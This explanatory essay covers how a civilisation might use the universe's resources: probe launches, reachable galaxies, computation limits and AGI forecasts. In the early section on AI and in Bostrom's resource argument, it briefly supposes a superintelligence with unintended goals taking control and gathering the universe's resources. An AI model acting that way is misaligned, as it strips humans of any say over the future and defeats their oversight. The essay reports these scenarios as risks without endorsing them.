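# How advanced AI might use the resources of the universe, and whether human values would last

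## What question is being asked, and why does it involve AI?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that could fly to another star, mine the planets and asteroids there, and build copies of itself from the material. The copies would fly on to further stars and do the same. Nobody has built one, but a group that could would have to decide before launch what the probes should build besides more probes. They could build habitats for people, computers that run simulated minds, or telescopes, or they could leave each system as they found it. The group could also tell the probes to wait for orders, but a radio message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about two and a half million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy.

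The group needs to answer three questions. The first is how much energy and matter the probes could reach, and how much anyone could do with them. The second is whose goals will decide the use, because rivals may launch probes too and the group may lose control of its own. The third is which uses would be good. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A government might win undisputed control of a galaxy and still use it badly, for example by filling it with monuments that nobody visits, and someone who had worked out the best use might have no say.

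The cosmic endowment is all the energy and matter that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Cosmic endowment* puts it at roughly 4 × 10^20 stars.

### Where AI comes in

The three-part question doesn't mention AI, but one reason to include it is practical. A journey to another star could outlast several generations, and a human crew would need air, food and company throughout. A probe would need none of these, but it would have to set up mines and factories in a place no one has seen, too far from home to get help. Software able to do that would come close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain, might design the probes as well as fly them.

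The long timescale is another reason the question involves AI. The people who wrote the instructions would die long before the probes reached most of their targets, and human institutions tend to reinterpret or forget their founders' wishes. An AI system might keep to the same instructions for as long as machines could repair its hardware and check its memory for errors. If so, a single choice by a few people could bind everything that comes after. This would be a case of lock-in, an event that greatly reduces the range of long-run outcomes that remain likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes the arrival of AGI as a key lock-in event, especially if humans hand control to AI systems, willingly or not. It predicts that other things will become fixed afterwards, including the legal rights of digital beings and the division of resources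 in space.

The AI might also have goals that nobody meant to give it. Developers train current systems instead of programming their goals directly, and training can produce something other than what the developers wanted. If a superintelligence with such goals took control, it would decide how to use the stars, and no human would have chosen that use. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that people could survive this and still lose nearly everything of value, if the AI conserved *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved the giant panda.

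### What the probes might build, and for whom

Most writing on the subject assumes technological maturity, the state in which nearly every technology that can be invented has been invented. It does so because a settlement programme that runs for millions of years would use anything like present engineering for only a small fraction of that time. In the long run, the programme would be limited mainly by physics.

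One technology that people expect at that stage is whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that person would. Emulations would be one kind of digital people, a term for all humanlike minds that run on computers, whether copied from brains or newly made. Digital people would need energy and hardware but no air or farmland, which is why so many proposals for using distant stars include them. Whether they would feel anything is disputed. A more extreme proposal is hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources, whether or not it contains anything like a person. Someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good has a reason to order the probes to build hedonium, but many others would consider a galaxy filled with it wasted.

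How strongly people would disagree over the orders depends on how much they value additional resources. People with saturating values are nearly satisfied by a modest amount. For example, someone who wants a long and comfortable life, good company and a healthy Earth would gain almost nothing from a second galaxy. People with linear values consider twice the resources always twice as good. Someone who wants there to be as much happiness as possible, with no upper limit, would value the second galaxy as much as the first.

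The same person can hold both kinds of preference. *Beyond Existential Risk* writes such a person's preferences as U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves, y is what they spend on moral goals, f levels off, and g is linear or close to it. In an invented example, f(x) = 100 ln x and g(y) = y. Another unit spent on oneself then adds about 100/x to the total, while one spent on moral goals always adds 1. These are equal at x = 100, so this person spends the first 100 units on themselves and the rest on moral goals. The moral share is half of a budget of 200 units and 99.99 percent of a budget of a million. As people get richer, even a weak moral preference could therefore come to direct nearly all of their spending, provided that it is linear and their private wants are not.

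That second proviso can fail. The essay mentions people who might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as others collect stamps. It also discusses wants that level off for each individual but not for the group. Someone who wants to be richer than everyone else is satisfied once they are, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. A linear moral preference can also be mistaken; for example, a believer might use galaxies to build temples to a favoured god.

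Moral views can saturate as well. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any one time live wonderfully happy and free lives on an Earth restored to natural paradise. Suppose someone could either have this world for certain or take a gamble with a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something even better. The essay reports a common-sense intuition that they should refuse the gamble, however good the prize. A person with strictly linear values would take it if the prize were more than a thousand times as good as the utopia, which would not be hard to reach with 10^20 stars available.

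### From Dyson to Forethought

In "Time Without End" (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out how life might continue indefinitely in an expanding universe on a finite amount of energy. In papers from 2003 onwards, beginning with "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that settling space late would be an enormous loss, and never settling it a far greater one. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made AI central to the question by arguing that the first superintelligent system might gain enough power to shape the whole future around its goals. In 2025 and 2026, Forethought examined how good the future would be if civilisation survived.

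That last step changes the subject. Bostrom had drawn a practical rule from his argument, which he called Maxipok. Under this rule, anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Someone who follows Maxipok tries to make sure that somebody is around to launch the probes, and has little reason to ask what the probes should build.

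*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares the value of ensuring humanity's survival with the value of improving the future if humanity survives. Suppose that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and that the future, if it does, will be 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8 percent of the best. Certain survival would raise it to 10 percent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Achieving the best feasible future whenever humanity survives would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. This ratio depends heavily on the 10 percent figure, which MacAskill chose for illustration, though he says it is close to his own view. If surviving civilisations are likely to turn out well, the ratio is much smaller. He also concedes that nobody knows how easy it is to improve the future in this way, and considers this the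 best argument against his position.

*Beyond Existential Risk* adds a case in which following Maxipok would be a mistake. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would also make civilisation 5 percent less valuable at every later time. The expected value of the future is 0.95 of what it could be with the government in place, and 0.99 without it. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government. The example works only if the 5 percent loss is permanent, which requires that people alive now can do things whose effects last that long.

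### How soon the question might matter

Even quite early AI could make the subject pressing, because whoever controls the first AGI systems may be able to decide who controls space, long before any probe leaves the solar system. Some people expect space settlement to follow quickly. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented to a wide readership in 2025, settlement begins around 2030.

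The AI Futures Project, which produced that scenario, is among those who expect advanced AI soonest. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no major deliberate slowdown. The main evidence was a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence from what they published, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly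 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, is at the late end of the forecasts. It asked a standing panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it would happen before 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it would happen after 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047.

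Other estimates fall in between. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now estimates 2028 or 2029. He also admits that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments pay attention. As of February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

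Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute counted only non-physical work, and required AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every such occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Mining an asteroid is physical work, so an AI could meet that definition and still be unable to run a probe. The research group AI Impacts, in a survey with answers from December 2024, asked researchers about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the researchers' 50 percent date for such machines as 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the 50 percent date in the same survey was 2098. A machine that can do every task could presumably fill every occupation, so the 56-year gap suggests that the answers depend a good deal on the wording.

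Recent forecasting track records count against the later dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. The institute's own survey provides a small example. Panelists predicted the length of software tasks, measured in a human expert's time, that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

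By contrast, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks of this kind mislead. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap has been growing. If he is right, a forecaster can score well on benchmark questions and still expect AGI too early. Neither argument establishes when AGI will arrive, but both ends of the range fall within the lifetimes of many people now alive, so the question of control is a practical one.

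### Physics, argument and moral judgement

Some answers to the three-part question deserve more confidence than others. The speed of light, the energy output of a star and the minimum energy a computation needs are established physics or follow from it. The number of galaxies within reach also depends on measurements of cosmic expansion, which are good, and on an assumed speed for the probes.

Claims about who will decide depend on conditions, such as whether an AI can copy its goals without error or whether holding a star system takes fewer resources than conquering it. An argument based on such conditions can be valid even if the outcome it describes never happens. The evidence for most of the premises is thin, because nobody has observed a civilisation spreading between stars.

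Claims about what counts as a good use of the universe's resources are moral judgements, so we can't choose between hedonium and a common-sense utopia by measuring the sky. People can still ask which is better without believing in objective moral facts. MacAskill suggests that someone who rejects such facts can ask what they would prefer after ideal reflection.

A single number often depends on all three kinds of claim. Arbital's entry uses its count of stars, which comes from cosmology, to estimate how much good life they could support. The estimate assumes that someone surrounds each star with solar panels and runs computers on the power, which is a guess about engineering. It also needs a figure for the computation that a human-like mind requires, which the entry describes as doubtful, and a value for each year of such a life, which is an ethical assumption. The entry labels the result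 "extreme handwaving". An error in the cosmology might change the total by a factor of ten, while someone who denies that a computation can have a life worth living will put the total at zero.

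## How much energy and matter could be reached?

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Earth intercepts about 2 × 10^17 watts of this, or one part in two billion, and nearly all the rest leaves the solar system unused. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, so capturing the Sun's whole output would multiply its energy supply by about 30 trillion.

The usual proposal for capturing the Sun's energy is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how to build one from material taken from Mercury, as the first stage of a plan for settling other galaxies. If half of Mercury's mass were made into mirrors and spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, each square metre would have 3.92 kilograms of mirror, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

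Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The Sun emits that much in about 80 minutes, but the builders could capture almost none of it at first. Armstrong and Sandberg assume they start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface, that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and that a tenth of this power goes into launching rock into space, at nine megajoules per kilogram. A square kilometre at Mercury's distance receives about 9 billion watts, so the first panels could lift about 33 kilograms a second. Five years of mining at that rate would supply the metal for about 670 square kilometres of new collectors, which would beam power back to Mercury and speed up the mining. They also allow five years to turn rock into working collectors. On these assumptions, dismantling the planet would take 31 years, with most of its mass removed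 in the last four.

### Why expansion limits travel

With the Sun's full output, a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies, but not to all the galaxies it can see, because the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. In the standard model of cosmology, the distances between them will eventually double every 12 billion years. Even light will then make less and less progress on a map that shows the galaxies where they are today. In each 12-billion-year period, a light signal will cover half as much of the map as in the period before, because the galaxies will have moved twice as far apart. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2, so the signal will never cover more than twice the map distance it covered in the first period, and it will pass a limited number of galaxies even with unlimited time.

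Distance on this map is comoving distance. If a(t) is the size of space at time t relative to its size today, and c is the speed of light, the farthest that a signal sent now can ever get is

R = ∫ c dt / a(t), taken from today to the infinite future.

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that R is 16.5 billion light years, and calls everything within it the affectable universe. The observable universe, which contains everything whose light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years on the same map. Astronomers can therefore photograph many galaxies that nothing sent from Earth will ever reach. The affectable universe has less than 5 percent of the observable universe's volume, and Ord estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies, compared with 400 billion in the observable universe.

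Probes travel more slowly than light, so they could reach less of the universe than a light signal could. A probe that maintained half the speed of light would get half as far, and the volume within its range would be an eighth as large. At a tenth of light speed, the volume would be a thousandth as large. Below about 0.2 percent of light speed, a probe launched from near Earth could not escape the Milky Way.

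The affectable universe is also shrinking. Each year its radius falls by about one light year, and about three galaxies, roughly one in every five billion, pass out of reach for good. Ord puts the loss at about 0.02 percent after a million years' delay, 2 percent after 100 million years and 20 percent after a billion. If waiting a year made the probes faster by even one part in five billion, it would make up for the galaxies lost in that year.

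All these figures depend on dark energy, the unexplained component of the universe that accelerates its expansion. The standard model treats dark energy's density as constant, which means that w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the number of affectable galaxies is still finite, but above −1/3 it has no limit. If w is below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilisation might have much less time than Ord's figures imply. In 2021 Ord wrote that the best estimates put w within about 10 percent of −1 but did not yet rule out the alternatives.

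### Launching the probes

Under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes travel directly from a few launch sites to every reachable galaxy, instead of hopping from one galaxy to the next. Each probe delivers a replicator, the part that makes copies. In their main design, the replicator weighs 30 grams, including the AI that runs it. They support this figure with examples from nature, such as an acorn, which can weigh one gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980.

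Electromagnetic guns or lasers near the Sun would provide the launch speed, so a probe would need fuel only to slow down at the other end. The fuel requirement is severe. For a replicator of mass m and a rocket whose exhaust leaves at a fraction u of light speed, stopping from speed v requires a launch mass of

M = m × exp(artanh(v/c) / u).

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate u at 0.0397 for a fission rocket. To stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light, such a rocket would have to weigh about 31 tonnes, roughly a million times the replicator's mass. Stopping it from 80 percent of light speed would take 32 million tonnes. They therefore give the faster probes fusion or antimatter rockets. They also consider a probe with no main rocket, which would rely on cosmic expansion to slow down and would suit only the most distant galaxies.

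| How the probe stops | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Launch energy, all probes | Time for the swarm to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 1.13 × 10^29 J | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 1.37 × 10^30 J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 40 | 5.27 × 10^29 J | 2.3 hours |
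| Cosmic expansion | 1 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 40 | 9.05 × 10^28 J | 24 minutes |

The six hours in the paper's title is the time needed to supply the energy to launch the fusion probes. At 80 percent of light speed, an object's kinetic energy is two thirds of mc², or 9 × 10^20 joules for a 15,000-kilogram probe. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.52 billion probes and 1.37 × 10^30 joules. If the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into power and the launchers waste half of that, 6.3 × 10^25 watts go into the probes. At that rate, supplying the energy takes about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

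On arrival, a replicator would dismantle a planet, build a swarm around the local star and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three generations of replicators would be enough to reach nearly every star.

None of this breaks a known law of physics, but much of it is engineering conjecture. Nobody has built an antimatter rocket, a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, or a device that still works after a billion years in space. Armstrong and Sandberg fill these gaps by assuming that people will eventually be able to do deliberately whatever nature already does, and that any task someone can perform can be automated.

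The plan could still work if some of its assumptions were badly wrong. If replicators had to weigh 500 tonnes, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years of the swarm's full output instead of six hours, which is still brief compared with the journey. Errors about rocket efficiency or intergalactic dust would be more damaging, and Armstrong and Sandberg name these as the weakest parts of the design. They assume a fission rocket achieves 90 percent of the theoretical maximum efficiency. At 50 percent, which they say current reactor designs could exceed, their formula gives a launch mass of about 3,500 tonnes instead of 31.

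The dust estimate is even more fragile. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about one probe in 31 would survive the longest trips, so their plan sends 40 to each galaxy. But survival falls exponentially as dust increases. With ten times as much dust, each of the farthest galaxies would need about 7 × 10^14 probes. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that an error of this size would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

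### Why published totals differ

Most of the difference between Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies and Armstrong and Sandberg's 4.13 billion comes from definitions, not from a disagreement about the size of the universe. Ord's total, which is 17.5 billion before rounding, is for a signal travelling at the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes start at 99 percent of light speed and then coast, and the expansion of the universe gradually slows anything that coasts. The probes can reach galaxies that are now up to 13.3 billion light years away, instead of 16.5 billion, which cuts the reachable volume by a factor of about 1.9. Coasting reduces range more at lower speeds. A probe that starts at half of light speed and coasts travels about half as far as one that stops along the way to get back up to speed.

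The remaining factor of about 2.2 comes from different galaxy counts. Armstrong and Sandberg use a count of 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe, from Gott and colleagues' *A Map of the Universe*. Ord uses a later estimate that also includes fainter galaxies. No single count is correct, because small galaxies are numerous and the total depends on where the cut-off is set.

Counting stars avoids that problem, but the estimates still vary. Arbital's figure of 4 × 10^20 stars equals Armstrong and Sandberg's number of galaxies multiplied by 100 billion stars per galaxy. *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of stars that our radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10^21, and Ord gives a range from 10^21 to 10^23. The launch date explains almost none of the variation, since even a delay of ten million years would reduce the total by only about 0.2 percent.

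A larger uncertainty is how much of the matter anyone could use. Ord puts the combined light of all the stars in the affectable universe at about 4 × 10^46 watts, but a star releases less than 0.1 percent of its mass as light over its whole life. The same matter would release 5.7 percent of its mass as light if it spiralled into a black hole, at least 57 times as much. A civilisation that could get energy this way would lose very little by arriving after many of the stars had burned out.

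But most matter is not in stars. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98 percent of the total, and Ord thinks it may be impossible to use either. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, treats dark matter as out of reach but assumes that a civilisation could eventually collect much of the gas. In his scenarios, civilisations convert between 1 and 5 percent of all matter into radiation, but he calls his estimates of how much matter a civilisation could burn, and how fast, "effectively pure guesses".

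### What stays in contact

Gravity holds some groups and clusters of galaxies together despite the expansion of the universe. The Local Group has 55 galaxies, and the Virgo cluster, 50 million light years away, has about 1,000. Clusters are the largest structures held together in this way. In about 150 billion years, no probe or message will be able to travel from one group or cluster to another. After that, no single project could use more than one cluster's matter, unless a civilisation had already gathered more from farther away. Ord's generous upper limit on what could be gathered is about 2 billion galaxies, which is how many are close enough to reach and return from.

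For the most distant settlements, contact with home ends much earlier. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) calculated how many messages a new colony could exchange with its home galaxy. In the time a probe moving at a fraction v of light speed takes to travel a distance d, light could travel d/v. Each one-way message then travels another d. These distances can total at most R, so the greatest distance that allows n messages satisfies d/v + nd = R. The share of the civilisation's final volume within that distance is 1/(1 + vn)³.

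If probes travel close to the speed of light, colonies in only 1/8 of the settled volume could send even a single message home. The rest could never confirm that the probes had arrived. If probes travel at about 26 percent of light speed, colonies in half of the settled volume could never report back. Nearby colonies could exchange many more messages with the Milky Way, about 2,770 for one in NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group at 6 million light years, and about 70 for one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away.

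This limit affects how far a civilisation would have reason to spread. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI that cared only about its home planet would still gather resources from the rest of the universe, to build better computers and defences. Olson points out that such an AI would gain nothing from galaxies too far away to send anything back, and so would presumably stop at about half the distance it could reach. Expansion would continue past that point if each colony had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy, or if the founders cared about what happened in places they could never observe.

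### Whether others have already taken a share

The calculations so far assume that nobody has claimed the other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg also ran their travel equations backwards and found that probes moving at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. Nobody has found any sign of such probes.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model a universe in which expanding civilisations, which they call "grabby", are common but still out of sight. Grabby civilisations all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and keep those regions unless another grabby civilisation displaces them. No civilisation that sees an empty sky, as we do, can arise inside these regions.

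Hanson and colleagues begin by noting that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. Suppose that advanced life requires n hard evolutionary steps, each of which would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time T is then proportional to T^n. For n = 6, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so most advanced life should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by a deadline: grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so a civilisation that sees empty space around it must have appeared before they reached that space.

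The model has three parameters. The number of hard steps is estimated from the timing of events in Earth's history, and the rate at which grabby civilisations appear is estimated by treating today's date as a typical one for their origin. The third, expansion speed, is inferred from the absence of visible alien territory. A civilisation that expands at half the speed of light is already halfway to us when its first light arrives, and a faster one is even closer. Slow expanders would appear as large patches in the sky. We see none, so on this model any grabby civilisations must expand very fast.

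On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each grabby civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants became grabby too, they would get less than 1 percent of the galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's total, even at the upper figure.

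One objection to this conclusion is that humans are not early. If advanced life can develop only around stars like the Sun, the calculation should exclude long-lived stars, and humans' timing needs little explanation. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's, when it might also arise on ocean worlds, which avoid many of the problems of planets around small stars. Nobody has observed life in either setting. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a response to the astronomer David Kipping, Hanson says he could "much more easily believe" a version of the rare-Earth idea in which life is common but almost always gets stuck early in a form it can't escape. He thinks the pressures to expand are obvious where expansion is possible.

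The assumption that expansion would be visible is more open to question. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky is evidence against civilisations that visibly transform whole galaxies, but does not rule out machines that spread quietly. Armstrong and Sandberg had estimated that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. Ord describes how probes might do this. They would settle each galaxy but delay any detectable activity until light from that activity could no longer get beyond the region they meant to settle. The delay would waste some starlight, which is a small part of a galaxy's usable energy.

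If alien territory looks only subtly different from the rest of the sky, Hanson and colleagues expect its borders to form long circular arcs that astronomers could search for. A civilisation that hid as Ord describes would leave no such arcs. We could then infer little from the empty sky about how fast others expand, or how many of the 4 to 20 billion galaxies are still unclaimed.

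## How much could be done with it, and would it pay to wait?

People who disagree about how to use the stars can still ask how much of what they value a star could provide. Most calculations give the answer in units of computation. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives the usual reason, which is that computing power would help with nearly every goal. Someone who values happiness could use it to run happy minds, and someone who values knowledge could use it to work things out and store the results. Even if the value lies in doing something, any action with an effect changes the state of the world, and the paper counts that change as information processing.

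Another measure is the observer-moment, a short stretch of a conscious being's life. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, Ćirković conjectures that a civilisation would try to have as many of these as possible over its history. He assumes that the maximum number of observers is proportional to the energy they use, so this measure also depends on the civilisation's energy budget. He calls the conjecture "highly uncertain" because we know so little about the physical basis of minds.

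Both measures leave out things that people might value. A galaxy that someone wants to keep wild does no computing, so a count of operations gives it no value. And if the goal is knowledge shared by a whole civilisation, computers that can never exchange messages are worth less than their total suggests. Sandberg and colleagues concede that if someone could turn energy into value without computing, their conclusions about when to use the energy would no longer follow.

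### What one erasure costs

A computer erases a bit when it sets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the memory loses entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in. Total entropy cannot fall, so at least as much must appear somewhere else, usually as heat in the surroundings. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the least energy this takes at temperature T:

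E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. This is the Landauer limit. At 300 K, a warm day on Earth, one erasure costs at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts would therefore pay for about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the limit at the same temperature as 3.5 × 10^13 bit operations per erg, or 3.5 × 10^20 per joule, which leads to the same total.

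Arbital reports a much lower estimate, about 10^42 computer operations a second for a star surrounded by solar panels. The two figures count different things, since one arithmetic operation on ordinary hardware overwrites many bits. A machine that must be fast and reliable also uses more than the minimum energy to overwrite each one. The lower figure would be right for hardware that used about 4 × 10^-16 joules per operation, or 130,000 times the Landauer limit. Nobody knows how close to the limit a mature technology could get.

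Other estimates are far higher. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, calculate that one solar mass could provide the energy for up to 7 × 10^69 erasures. They assume that the mass itself is converted into energy, which yields about 1,500 times as much as a Sun-like star gives off as light over its whole life. They also assume that the computer runs at 2.73 K, the present temperature of the cosmic background radiation left over from the Big Bang, which reduces the energy needed for each erasure by a factor of about 110.

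| What pays for the erasures | Temperature | Number of erasures |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's light for one second | 300 K | 1.3 × 10^47 |
| The Sun's light for 10 billion years | 300 K | 4 × 10^64 |
| The Sun's whole mass, as energy | 2.73 K | 7 × 10^69 |
| The Sun's whole mass, as energy | 2.67 × 10^-30 K | 7 × 10^99 |

The temperature in the last row is the coldest that the sky will ever get, if dark energy stays constant.

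A cold computer around a bright star would have to be enormous, because a surface at 30 K radiates only one ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre as one at 300 K. To shed the Sun's full output at 30 K, the outermost layer of a swarm would need a radius about 170 times Earth's distance from the Sun, compared with 1.7 times at 300 K. But the colder computer could erase ten times as many bits with the same energy.

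### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can do most of its work without erasing any. An AND gate, a basic component of ordinary computers, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information and must dissipate heat. A Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. A second Toffoli gate would restore the original inputs, so no information is lost. In principle, Toffoli gates can carry out any computation without dissipating heat. Wolf (2018), in *Second Thoughts on the Second Law*, explains that Landauer was correcting John von Neumann, who had believed that every bit operation requires kT ln 2 of energy.

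The physicist Charles Bennett showed how to do this without leaving the memory full of intermediate results. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then retraces its steps until the working memory is blank again. It uses up energy only in setting up the input and writing down the answer.

Real machines would still have to erase some data, because heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit. Correcting the error moves the unwanted randomness into spare memory, which the computer must eventually clear. Wolf shows that the energy needed to erase a string depends on how far a computer can compress it. For example, a short program generates the first billion digits of π, so a reversible computer can run the program backwards and turn the digits into blanks using almost no energy. Errors are random and hardly compress at all, so erasing them takes nearly the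 maximum energy per bit.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that in the most realistic models of reversible computers, pushing a calculation forward causes something like friction. Taking each step more slowly reduces the entropy produced by this friction but leaves more time for errors. If a step takes time τ, it produces entropy of roughly a/τ + bτ, where a measures the friction and b the error rate. This total is lowest when τ = √(a/b), so running ever more slowly does not reduce it to zero.

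Reversible computing therefore removes the limit on steps but not on erasures. A machine that erased one bit for every million steps could run about 10^53 steps a second on the Sun's power.

### Dyson's plan to think for ever

Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, looked for a way to get an infinite amount of thought from a finite store of energy, which would seem impossible if every computer must erase something. He assumed that consciousness depends on a brain's structure and not its material, so that life could move into bodies suited to extreme cold. He also assumed a scaling law, under which a copy of a creature with all its energies reduced by some factor, in surroundings whose temperature is reduced by the same factor, has exactly the same experiences, but more slowly by that factor. Dyson acknowledged that no experiment could test this.

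Under the scaling law, a creature at half the temperature thinks half as fast and uses a quarter of the power, so each thought costs half as much energy. Dyson wrote the power as

m = kfQθ²,

where θ is the creature's temperature, Q is the entropy it produces in one moment of consciousness, and f is a constant that makes a moment last one second at 300 K. A human gives off about 200 watts, which makes Q about 10^23 bits.

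Cooling alone would not make a finite store of energy last forever. The heat a creature produces falls as the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls as the cube, so below a certain temperature it can't get rid of its own heat. It therefore has to stay above that temperature and keep using energy at some minimum rate, which eventually exhausts the store. Dyson's solution was for a society to hibernate for a growing share of the time, while its radiators went on shedding heat.

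He let the temperature and the share of time the society spends awake both fall as t^-α, where t is the age of the universe. The society's total experience is then proportional to ∫ t^-2α dt, which grows without limit if α is no more than 1/2. Its total energy use is proportional to ∫ t^-3α dt, which stays finite if α is more than 1/3. Any α above 1/3 and up to 1/2 therefore gives unlimited experience for a finite amount of energy.

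Dyson chose 3/8. Once the universe was 100 million times its present age, a society that started at 300 K would have cooled to 0.3 K. It would be awake for a thousandth of the time and, while awake, think at a thousandth of its original speed. On average, it would have one moment of consciousness every 12 days and use a billionth of its original power. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present humanity would need about 6 × 10^30 joules for all future time. He described this as eight hours of the Sun's output, but it is closer to four and a half.

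Dyson assumed a universe without dark energy, in which the sky would keep cooling for ever. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that his plan fails if expansion accelerates as the standard model predicts. Such a universe has a horizon beyond which nothing can ever reach us, and the horizon gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature, which Sandberg and colleagues put at 2.67 × 10^-30 K. Staying any colder would take a refrigerator, which uses energy. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts.

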